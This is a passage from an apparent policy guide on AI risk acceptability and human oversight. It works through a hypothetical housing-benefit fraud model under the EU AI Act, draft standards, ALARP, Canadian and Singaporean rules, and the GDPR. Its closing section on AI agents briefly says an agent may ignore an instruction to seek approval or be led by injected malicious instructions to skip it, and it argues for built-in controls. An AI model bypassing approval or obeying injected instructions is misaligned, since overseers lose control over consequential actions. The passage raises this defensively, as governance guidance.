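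The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Suppose the supplier decides that no hazard may cause more than five families a year to lose their homes. Late income records, outdated addresses, confused names and misread joint tenancies each affect five families. Every hazard meets the limit, but in total 20 families a year lose their homes, so the supplier needs a separate limit for the total.

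Providers must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. They must also consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters here because eviction also affects claimants' children. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A shortage of department staff to answer appeals is largely outside the provider's duty, and the department has to address it in its own assessment of effects on rights.

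Article 9 doesn't define "acceptable" or set any level of risk that a provider may not exceed.

### The draft standard on risk management

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18228, turns Article 9 into a longer procedure. Before analysing any risk, a provider needs a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk, and management is responsible for that policy. The provider then follows much the same steps as ISO 14971 sets out for medical-device makers, from identifying hazards to collecting information after launch. Once it has applied its controls, it verifies that they work, evaluates each residual risk, checks that the controls are complete and evaluates the overall residual risk.

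The criteria must be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One supplier could therefore set its limit at two lost homes a year and another at 25. A system that causes 20 would fail the first supplier's criteria and pass the second's, though the harm to families would be the same. This freedom has some justification, because no single number could suit a benefits system, an exam-marking tool and a surgical robot. But it also lets suppliers set lax criteria unless someone outside the company examines their reasons. An annex to the draft covers the objective evidence behind such criteria and could give an outside examiner a starting point.

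Another annex covers how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set acceptability criteria for "interferences" with them. It is informative, so it sets no requirements. In EU law, an interference with a right is not always a violation. For example, a department may lawfully check claimants' income if the check has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. A provider can therefore accept some interferences, but none with absolute rights such as freedom from torture. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, the companion draft on quality management, refers readers to this annex, which it cites by an earlier letter, for the "scope and strength" of rights.

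According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which cites an analysis by the European Commission's research centre, no other product standard under the EU's common framework for product rules has to cover fundamental rights. The bodies that check products for compliance will therefore be new to assessing them.

As of December 2026, the draft is not yet a European standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission before the public enquiry. In Germany, the public could comment on CEN-CENELEC's draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026. The drafters still have to address the comments, and the criteria and annexes may change.

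### The missing benefit-risk clause

The draft standard prEN 18228 leaves out the benefit-risk analysis in ISO 14971. Under ISO 14971, if a residual risk fails the manufacturer's criteria and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may examine whether the device's medical benefits outweigh the risk. For example, a surgeon may reasonably use a heart valve that carries a serious risk if the patient would probably die without it. The 2019 edition places this analysis between evaluating the residual risk and checking that the controls are complete. The contents of prEN 18228 list those two steps consecutively, with no benefit-risk analysis elsewhere.

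The most likely reason is the law that the standard supports. EU medical-device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) point out that the European Commission copied much of this wording into its proposal for the AI Act but left out the benefit-risk ratio. They write that it is "not clear why". The European Parliament proposed that providers weigh risk measures against a system's potential benefits, but the final Article 9 doesn't include this. A benefit-risk clause in the standard would let providers accept risks on a ground that the article doesn't mention.

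Lawyers disagree about whether a provider may take benefits into account. Some argue that the word "acceptable" is broad enough to include them, and that supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated aims. Others point out that the Act concentrates on preventing harm and gives providers no procedure for counting a system's usefulness in its favour. Until a court decides, a provider that accepts a high residual risk only because its system is very useful is taking a legal risk.

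Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find the balancing elsewhere in the Act, in how lawmakers sorted systems into risk classes. For example, the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work but makes an exception for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion may be just as deep in the excepted cases, but the purpose is more important. In their reading, lawmakers weighed the expected harm against a system's purpose, and then the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, similarly describes the Act as a compromise between protecting fundamental rights and obtaining the expected benefits of AI.

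There is a good argument for treating medical devices differently. The patient who bears the risk of a heart valve usually also gets the benefit, and can normally refuse the operation. In the housing example, the department saves money while wrongly suspended claimants bear the harm without having agreed to it.

### What the housing system gains and costs

Suppose that each of the 4,000 correct flags saves or recovers £1,500, the system costs £1 million a year, and the department values the average harm from a wrongful suspension at £2,000. This harm excludes the arrears because the department pays them later.

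| Item | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved or recovered | 4,000 × £1,500 | £6 million |
| Cost of the system | – | −£1 million |
| Harm from wrongful suspensions | 1,000 × £2,000 | −£2 million |
| **Net gain** | | **£3 million** |

The department gains £5 million before counting any harm. With 1,000 wrongful suspensions, it breaks even if the average harm is £5,000 per suspension. It therefore needs to know only whether the average is above or below that.

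The £2,000 average combines late payments with lost homes. If the department values a late payment at £1,000, the 980 late payments account for £980,000 of the £2 million. This leaves £1.02 million for the 20 lost homes, or £51,000 each. Few officials who approved the £2,000 figure would realise that they had also valued the loss of a family's home at £51,000. If each lost home were valued at £201,000 instead, the net gain would disappear.

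The result also depends on what would happen without the system. Suppose caseworkers would have caught 2,500 unsound claims and wrongly suspended 400 valid ones in the same working hours. The system then adds 1,500 correct suspensions, worth £2.25 million, and 600 wrongful ones, which do £1.2 million of harm. After paying for the system, the net gain is only £50,000. The comparison can also favour a system that replaces officials who make more mistakes than it does.

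A system with a net benefit overall can still do more harm than good in one group of cases. Suppose 500 of the flags concern claimants with irregular earnings, and only 200 of these are right. The 200 correct flags save £300,000. The 300 wrong ones lead to 285 late payments and 15 lost homes, valued together at £1.05 million using the values above. If the department stopped suspending payments to this group on the basis of a flag, its net gain would rise from £3 million to £3.75 million.

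Assessors should treat forecast savings as uncertain, just as they do harms, because people who want a project approved have a reason to be optimistic. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated income averaging rather than AI, unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. Officials had forecast savings of about A$4.8 billion, but the royal commission that investigated the scheme found that it had saved about A$0.4 billion and cost nearly A$1 billion, not counting the settlement with its victims.

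### Who gains and who loses

The £3 million is a gain only if everyone's pounds count equally and the £6 million is new money. Neither assumption is safe.

Most of the £6 million is a transfer to the public budget from households that weren't entitled to it. The British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, the Green Book, leaves such transfers out of its estimate of total social value because one person's gain is another's loss. Without the £6 million, the system costs £1 million and does £2 million of harm, for a net loss of £3 million. This probably understates the system's value, since many people would not count a dishonest claimant's loss, and the system may also deter unsound claims. But some of the 4,000 households made honest mistakes and may be poor. An assessor should state whether the total describes the department's budget or society as a whole.

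A pound also matters more to someone with little money. The 2022 edition of the Green Book allows for this with a weight that depends on income. Someone on half the median income gets a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46. If the wrongly suspended claimants have half the median income and taxpayers have the median, the weighted harm is about £4,925 per case. The department's net gain then falls from £3 million to about £75,000, and it becomes a loss if the claimants are slightly poorer.

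The department could avoid part of the problem by paying £2,000 to every wrongly suspended claimant. It would still be £3 million better off, and those whose harm was £2,000 or less would lose nothing overall. But it would have to find all 1,000 claimants, including those who never appealed, and £2,000 would be far too little for the 20 families without a home.

### The case for cost-benefit analysis

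In a cost-benefit analysis, an assessor values a project's effects in money as far as possible and approves the project if the gains exceed the losses. The strongest reason for doing this with the housing system is that claimants' losses otherwise hardly appear in the department's accounts. Without the £2 million entry for those losses, the system seems to make £5 million a year, and nobody has to explain why protecting claimants is worth any money. The department also has a limited budget for safeguards, and if it spends £500,000 to prevent £50,000 of harm, it can't spend that money where it would prevent more.

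Economists often defend the result with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. The housing system passes the test by the department's figures, but only because the test doesn't require the department to pay the compensation. The defence is much stronger if the department does compensate the claimants.

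Some losses are also difficult to price. Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, concluded that it couldn't express the impact on fundamental rights in money. Courts do sometimes put a figure on such harm, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. The award compensated him for a past breach and didn't permit the Commission to transfer anyone's data for €400, though a defender of cost-benefit analysis can cite it as evidence that pricing is possible.

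### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

British safety law has a stricter standard, often called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). It goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed when part of a mine roadway collapsed. An employer has to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more, not just slightly more, than the reduction is worth.

Suppose the housing department can add three safeguards, each on top of the previous one. The costs and effects are invented.

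| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Cost ÷ harm prevented | Cost-benefit analysis | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency payments within a week | £400,000 | £1 million | 0.4 | Adopt | Adopt |
| Advisers who negotiate with landlords | £300,000 | £200,000 | 1.5 | Reject | Adopt |
| A complete rebuild of the income database | £2.5 million | £100,000 | 25 | Reject | Reject |

What counts as "grossly" more is open to dispute. At the Sizewell B nuclear inquiry in the 1980s, Britain's safety regulator suggested a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Either factor would give the results in the table.

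Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommended ALARP for the AI Act because it allows for cost but strongly favours precaution. They opposed the European Commission's original wording, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Read literally, this would require even the £2.5 million rebuild. In 2010, the Commission had objected to a version of ISO 14971 that let manufacturers consider costs. Afterwards, the bodies that certify medical devices reported being unsure where manufacturers could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to keep economic considerations in a separate document. A rule that companies can't follow openly may therefore give regulators less information about how companies make decisions.

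The final Act requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". This doesn't clearly solve the problem, because the rebuild is also technically feasible. But the requirement covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, which gives the provider some room to argue that the rebuild is too expensive.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that people can disagree about what is reasonable, that a company has a financial interest in deciding that a safeguard costs too much, and that an uncompromising rule might at least deter careless companies. But they argue that under such a rule, companies would in practice stop at whatever their industry regards as the state of the art, which may reflect competition more than the public interest. Under ALARP, companies would have to give reasons that a regulator could examine.

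A system can meet ALARP and still not be worth having. A department could adopt every reasonable safeguard for a system that catches only ten unsound claims a year and still expose claimants to risk for almost no benefit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore also want providers to compare the remaining risk with the overall benefit, a comparison that can count against a system as well as for it.

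### Rights as limits

Some philosophers reject the idea that enough benefit to other people can justify violating someone's rights. John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that justice gives each person an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole can't override. A person may accept pain today for a benefit tomorrow because they get both. That reasoning doesn't justify a department making one family homeless to save many taxpayers small sums, because the family gets almost nothing in return. Habermas's objection to balancing also supports this view. He argues that a right which can always be outweighed protects nobody firmly.

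EU law partly supports this view. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit on a right must be necessary and proportionate, and must respect the essence of that right. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that harm to the recognised core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose. They also argue that the AI Act puts severity before probability, because it bans some practices regardless of how often they would cause harm. If the housing system selected claimants by ethnicity, the department couldn't defend it by showing that it saved £60 million instead of £6 million.

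This position is harder to apply to mistakes. Every benefits office, with or without AI, sometimes stops a payment it should have made. If no risk to a right were ever acceptable, the state couldn't check claims at all. Robert Nozick, who also thought of rights as limits, raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. Ethnic selection is easy to prohibit because the department does it on purpose and can stop, but it is much less clear what an absolute limit would require for a 1 in 5,000 chance that a claimant loses a home by mistake.

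Someone who sees rights as limits can reply that the limits apply to how the department treats people, not to every bad outcome. The department could guarantee that it will never suspend a payment without giving the claimant notice, a reason and a quick way to object, regardless of the savings it gives up. These guarantees don't remove all risk, but they prevent the department from saving money by denying claimants a hearing. This version of the position seems the most useful for an assessment, because an assessor can check whether the department has kept each guarantee.

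### A formula for proportionality

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues try to give rights more weight than they get in a cost-benefit analysis while still allowing comparisons. They build on Alexy's theory of balancing and use the three tests he describes. A measure must be suitable, meaning it advances some aim. It must be necessary, meaning no equally effective measure does less damage to competing values. And the importance of the aim must justify the remaining damage.

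The necessity test can lead the department to change the housing system before anyone weighs money against rights. Suppose the department gives flagged claimants two weeks' notice to send proof, and keeps paying them in the meantime. This costs another £300 on each of the 4,000 unsound claims, or £1.2 million in total. If the notice reduces the harm from £2 million to £400,000, the net gain still rises to £3.4 million. Giving notice recovers less money, so it is arguably not an equally good method, but the department would need a strong reason to choose immediate suspension when that is worse for claimants and worse overall.

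For the last test, Novelli and colleagues use a simplified version of Alexy's weight formula:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

Here, I is how much a risk class and its legal duties interfere with the system's purpose. C is how important it is, in the particular situation, to protect the values the system endangers. Wx and Wy are the general importance of the purpose and of the endangered values. Novelli and colleagues set I at 1 for minimal risk, 2 for limited risk, 4 for high risk and 16 for a ban, and C at 1 for light, 2 for moderate, 4 for severe and 16 for major. They suggest keeping W between 1 and 4, because the legal duties are too weak below that range and too strict above it.

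If the purpose and the endangered values have the same general importance, the formula gives these results:

| Importance of protecting claimants | Minimal risk | Limited risk | High risk | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | **1** | **2** | **4** | 16 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | **1** | **2** | 8 |
| Severe | 0.25 | 0.5 | **1** | **4** |
| Major | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | **1** |

The values in bold are in the acceptable range. If protecting claimants has moderate importance, the housing system could be in the limited-risk or high-risk class. If the importance is severe, the system could be high-risk or banned, and the formula doesn't determine which. Two assessors could easily differ by one level about a six-week suspension, so they may disagree about whether the system should be legal.

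Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can set binding numerical values for rights in advance, but say assessors can make the comparisons without numbers. Their worked example gives C a value of 8, which isn't on their scale. The formula is more useful as a list of judgements to defend than as a calculation. An assessor has to consider how much a safeguard would reduce the system's usefulness, which a list of harms leaves out. Novelli and colleagues also want assessors to consider the risks created by regulation, including those of whatever would replace a banned system.

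### Who accepts the remaining risk

An organisation that sets its own criteria can choose them after seeing the results. If the supplier's tests predict 20 lost homes a year, the organisation can set the limit at 25 and call the risk acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for similar behaviour, in which companies choose methods of measuring risk that put their systems in a lower class or reduce their duties. A company could also avoid collecting data on a harm and then report that it had observed none. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make a convenient choice easier to notice.

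The same precaution would work for benefits. The housing department could publish the net gain with and without the £6 million transfer, and with a low and a high value for a lost home. It could also record and date its acceptability criteria before testing begins. If it later raised the limit from 5 lost homes to 25, it would have to explain the change.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that engineers or standards bodies have the legitimacy to decide alone how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. They want regulators to give guidance and the people affected to take part. In the housing example, tenants could help decide how long a suspension may last and what notice the department must give. A limit of 25 lost homes would also be harder to defend to tenants who might lose theirs. But tenants shouldn't decide alone, since taxpayers and other claimants also have an interest in stopping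 unsound payments.

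## How the rating decides the level of human oversight

The housing department might accept the remaining risk only if caseworkers check the system's flags. So far it has suspended payment on all 5,000 flagged claims. Singapore and Canada each have a method for using a risk rating to set the degree of human involvement. The EU's AI Act instead lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, and European data protection law gives claimants extra rights if no human really took part in a decision.

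### Singapore's grid

PDPC distinguishes between humans in, over and out of the loop. A doctor is in the loop when an AI system suggests possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition and the doctor chooses one. To choose well, the doctor needs to know which factors the system used and how it weighted them. A driver is over the loop when a navigation system plans the route but the driver can change it to avoid a traffic jam. When humans are out of the loop, nobody can override the system.

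To choose a mode, an organisation places its use of AI in a grid with two levels of probability of harm and two of severity. PDPC leaves each organisation to define harm and decide where "low" ends and "high" begins. Its worked example is an online shop that wants to recommend food automatically, based on what customers have browsed and bought. A poor recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy. PDPC concludes that the shop needs no human intervention, whether poor recommendations are common or rare, but should review this choice regularly.

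| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | No mode given | No mode given |
| **Low severity** | Out of the loop (online shop) | Out of the loop (online shop) |

PDPC doesn't recommend an oversight mode for the high-severity cells, where organisations most need advice, and it doesn't assign the over-the-loop mode to any cell. It adds that a person should be able to take control of a safety-critical system or, where that is impossible, the system should be able to shut down safely.

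An organisation may also consider whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether people can reverse it or obtain redress, and whether human involvement is feasible. Feasibility was a major factor for Grab, a ride-hailing company that makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would require more than 800 people working at once, mostly to prevent minor inconvenience. Grab therefore left humans out of the loop. PDPC's account of the case doesn't mention drivers' earnings, which a poor allocation model could reduce.

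One product can also use two modes of oversight. Suade Labs, which sells software that helps financial institutions comply with regulation, keeps a human in the loop for the results because interpreting them takes expertise and a mistake could be expensive. It puts a human over the loop for tuning the model because customers differ on whether they would rather have false alarms or miss a few cases.

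Impracticality is a poor reason to remove human oversight when the possible harm is severe. PDPC points out that nobody can approve each trade in high-speed trading, but that doesn't reduce the loss from a bad trade. A trading firm could limit the size of the trades that its system makes alone and have a person approve anything larger.

In the housing example, the severity is high because a family could lose its home. The probability is low for a single claim but high over a year of claims. Either rating leads to the same result, because PDPC leaves both high-severity cells blank. The other factors favour a human in the loop, since some families can't get their homes back and checking the flags is feasible. At half an hour each, 5,000 flags a year, or about 20 per working day, would take 2,500 hours, which is less than two full-time caseworkers work in a year.

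Another department could interpret the same blank cells and put a supervisor over the loop. The supervisor would probably notice if suspensions suddenly doubled, but not if the system confused two claimants with the same name.

### Canada's rule for final decisions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is binding on federal departments and covers every impact level. Systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points at which a person intervenes, and a person must make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the directive was last amended on 24 June 2025, with changes to transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring. The amended directive still requires more human involvement at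 higher impact levels.

The directive applies even if an official signs each decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that only recommend approving or denying a benefit, and pilots whose outputs affect real clients. Launching an investigation into someone's conduct also counts as an administrative decision, so the housing system would be covered even if the department used its flags only to choose whom to investigate. A program that just applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, is outside the directive because it doesn't replace anyone's judgement.

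With 62 mitigation points, the housing system is at Level II and may suspend all 5,000 payments by itself, but with 61 it is at Level III and a caseworker must decide each case. That one point can come from a safeguard that does nothing for wrongly suspended claimants, so ignoring the 15% deduction would be safer when determining whether a person must make the final decision.

The deduction applies only to safeguards the team reports in the questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada, carrying out the duties attached to a level doesn't change the level, and only a new assessment with updated information can. A department that assigns caseworkers to the flags, as Level III requires, therefore still has a Level III system.

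The department also has to define which decision the system makes. If the system only proposes suspensions, caseworkers have to decide 5,000 cases a year at Level III. If it also approves the other 95,000 claims, the rule requires a person to decide those too, because it makes no exception for decisions in the claimant's favour. At half an hour each, 100,000 decisions would take about 31 full-time caseworkers. Most of them would be checking claims the system had already approved, even though the families at risk of losing their homes are among the 5,000 proposed suspensions.

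Canada also requires approval of some systems themselves. Under the April 2023 text of the directive, a department's deputy head had to approve a Level III system before it went into operation, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve a Level IV system. They can question whether the department should use the system at all, which a caseworker reviewing one claim usually can't.

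Neither kind of approval will reveal much unless someone records how often caseworkers disagree with the system. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal that preceded the 2025 amendment, suggested that departments document complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems.

### What overseers must be able to do under the AI Act

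Article 14 of the AI Act will apply to high-risk systems, including those that decide who is eligible for public benefits, once the postponed duties begin. A provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
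- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. It requires people to approve each decision in only one case. Article 14 alone might therefore allow the housing department to suspend payments automatically while a trained supervisor monitors the system. Canada would not allow this at Level III.

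Providers and deployers share the work of human oversight. The software company might build a screen that shows why the system flagged a claim and a button that cancels the suspension. Under another article, the department must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The department is mostly at fault if it gives caseworkers the screen but no time to read it.

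The requirement to stop a system safely also has to cover decisions the system has already made. If the supervisor halts the housing software because of a faulty data feed, the suspensions it has already made may remain in force. For claimants, a safe stop would restart payments until someone has checked the flags. The supplier has to build this in, and the department has to agree to it.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as identifying people at a distance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. Checking separately matters because the second person can then catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose the system produces 100 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 10% of them. One checker would let 10 through. Two checkers whose mistakes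 are independent would let through one on average, but if the second always copied the first, 10 would still get through.

The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so governments can remove the check where people may need it most.

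Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws say too little about the quality of oversight and about how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. Article 14 of the AI Act supports this criticism. It requires that overseers be able to override the system, but sets no minimum review time and no share of mistakes they should catch.

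### Which decisions are significant

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and protects the person, or if the person has explicitly consented.

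A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status. The EU guidelines on Article 22 give the denial of housing benefit as an example. Similarly significant effects include being refused credit or a job. To identify these, the guidelines suggest considering whether a decision substantially affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its effects last, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. The six-week suspension doesn't need to be assessed against these factors because it has a legal effect, stopping a payment to which the claimant has a legal right.

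It can be harder to establish which step in a process is the decision. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (automated decision-making), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, broadly defines a decision as a conclusion reached after some analysis that may influence what happens or engage a person's rights. A shop that automatically rejects certain payment cards is applying a rule that a human has already set. The housing model does more, because it evaluates each claimant's data and no official has decided in advance which combinations of facts deserve a flag.

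Software that only sorts cases can still affect their outcomes if officials examine one group with more suspicion than another. Organisations sometimes argue that sorting is all their software does. *When is a decision automated* describes a visa tool that the British Home Office defended as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the legal case against it.

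In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had calculated a loan applicant's probability of repaying, and argued that the bank that refused the loan had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny having decided anything, while the bank might be unable to explain the score. *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA* (De Cooman and Dejaer, 2024) discusses the consequences of the case.

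The same reasoning could apply to a software company that runs the housing model. If the department suspends payment almost every time the model raises a flag, the flag may count as the decision, even if a caseworker's name is on the letter. An EU department would then probably need a law that authorises the automated decision and protects claimants. Consent would be a weak basis, because someone who needs help with the rent can hardly refuse.

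### What counts as meaningful involvement

A department can avoid Article 22 by having people make the decisions, but only if their involvement is real. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), quotes the EU guidelines, under which an organisation can't escape the article by "fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

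The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes its four parts, covering people, technology and design, process, and governance. Reviewers have to consider relevant factors that the algorithm doesn't. In the housing department, a reviewer might learn from a phone call that a claimant's income looks higher only because an employer paid two months' wages at once. A reviewer who sees only the system's score can't find this out, however careful they are.

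Human involvement at the wrong stage doesn't count either. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* discusses recruitment software that scores how well applicants fit a job. Managers and specialists help to design and configure the models, but the ICO doesn't regard this as meaningful involvement in the scores, because it happens long before the software assesses a particular person. Similarly, the housing department's caseworkers could help to design the model and still have no part in deciding a claim.

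LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the British public sector, adds that a review should be timely and competent. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and allows lighter arrangements where it is lower, which links the quality of a review to the risk rating. Canada's directive does this in part. Under its April 2023 text, staff need no training at Level I, but have to complete courses at Level III and repeat them at Level IV. The directive doesn't specify how thorough a caseworker's review must be.

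Suppose the housing department gives one caseworker an hour a day to review the 20 new flags, or three minutes for each. The caseworker sees a score but no income records, and needs a manager's permission to reject a flag. A person formally makes every decision, but this arrangement would probably fail the European tests. It would be much more likely to pass if the caseworker had half an hour per flag, access to the file, time to contact the claimant and the power to keep paying them.

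The ICO (2026), in its assessment of the likely effects of new guidance, reports evidence that many organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. That makes it risky for an assessor to write "human in the loop" on a form without describing what the human does.

### Review before or after the decision

British law still distinguishes between decisions with and without meaningful human involvement, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows an organisation to make significant decisions by automated means alone if it provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. This could affect the housing department, since many claims include details of a disability.

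The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. When judging this, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. On 31 March 2026, the ICO updated its draft guidance to reflect the Act (ICO, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026). The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that rubber-stamping an algorithm's recommendation won't meet the standard in the guidance.

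Colorado has also moved towards review after the decision. Its 2024 AI Act never took effect. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, so human participation doesn't automatically exempt a tool, whereas under the GDPR it can. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November, and noted that California's rules on automated decisions by businesses start the same day.

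According to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), the Colorado law covers decisions about education, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care, essential government services and public benefits. Organisations must notify people before using an automated tool in these decisions. After an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it, and to tell the person how to correct wrong data or ask for meaningful human review. People can't sue under the law. The state's attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 organisations normally get 60 days to fix a violation.

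In August, Colorado officials proposed both a lower and a higher threshold for material influence, and on 6 October they issued an interim draft of the rules. On 26 October the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. Businesses' complaint about the short notice is fair, but a year's delay would also leave people without the right to a review for another year.

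Review on request costs much less than checking every case and concentrates on people who believe the decision was wrong, but it misses those who don't ask. If 300 of the 1,000 wrongly suspended housing claimants request a review and all of them succeed, the other 700 still go without their money until the department notices the mistake some other way. Those least able to deal with official letters may also be the most likely to lose their homes. Even a claimant who asks may already have missed a rent payment, especially if the explanation takes 30 days to arrive.

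It therefore seems better to check decisions that stop essential income beforehand, and to offer review on request as well. Review on request would usually be enough for a decision that someone can easily reverse, such as a refused library reservation.

### Which actions of an AI agent need approval

All these rules assume that a process leads to an identifiable decision. To complete one task, an AI agent may take dozens of steps, such as searching a database, writing to a claimant and changing a payment. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recognises that people can't continuously watch every step. Under its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), organisations choose which actions need a person's approval.

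IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the person and the agent work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps. At the third, the agent works more independently and needs approval only for critical steps or when something fails. At the loosest, the agent works without approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

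For agents, IMDA's risk assessment considers not only how much the organisation can tolerate errors but also what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions. An agent that can only read a database is less dangerous than one that can also change it. Harm is more likely when the agent has more freedom to plan its own work, when the task is more complex, and when the agent has more contact with outside systems, through which attackers can send it malicious instructions.

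IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database it doesn't normally need. Users may add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain price. If the housing department replaced its model with an agent, it could apply these criteria as follows.

| Action | Approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a claim with income records | No, if the agent has read-only access | It changes nothing |
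| Send a claimant a request for payslips | Yes, though staff could approve a standard letter once | Nobody can recall the letter |
| Suspend a payment | Yes, with a written reason | High stakes; some effects are irreversible |
| Flag every claim on one street within an hour | Yes, before any further step | Unusual behaviour |
| Restart a suspended payment | Yes, on a literal reading | IMDA lists payments as irreversible |

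The last row would produce a bad result for claimants. A department can usually recover money it has paid by mistake, but a family that misses the rent may not get its home back. It would be better to require approval for stopping payments and let the agent restart them without it, at least up to a fixed amount. IMDA suggests that systems refuse an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. This would protect claimants from wrongful suspensions on a Sunday, but it would also prevent the agent from restarting a payment before the rent is due on Monday.

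A list of actions can also miss harm from inaction. If the agent puts a difficult claim aside and never returns to it, the claimant receives nothing, even though the agent hasn't taken any step that needs approval. The department could set a time limit after which every unfinished claim goes to a caseworker.

Dayos, a company that automates business software, uses risk to decide how much its AI agent can do. It scored each type of internal IT request on how serious a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed and how feasible human review was. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. None of PDPC's three modes from 2020 excludes the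 AI entirely, since even the strictest has it make recommendations.

The department would also have to ensure that an agent can't skip the approval. Telling it in writing to ask first is a weak control, because the agent may ignore the instruction or an attacker may persuade it to. IMDA prefers limits built into the surrounding system. For example, the payment software could reject any suspension without a caseworker's authorisation.

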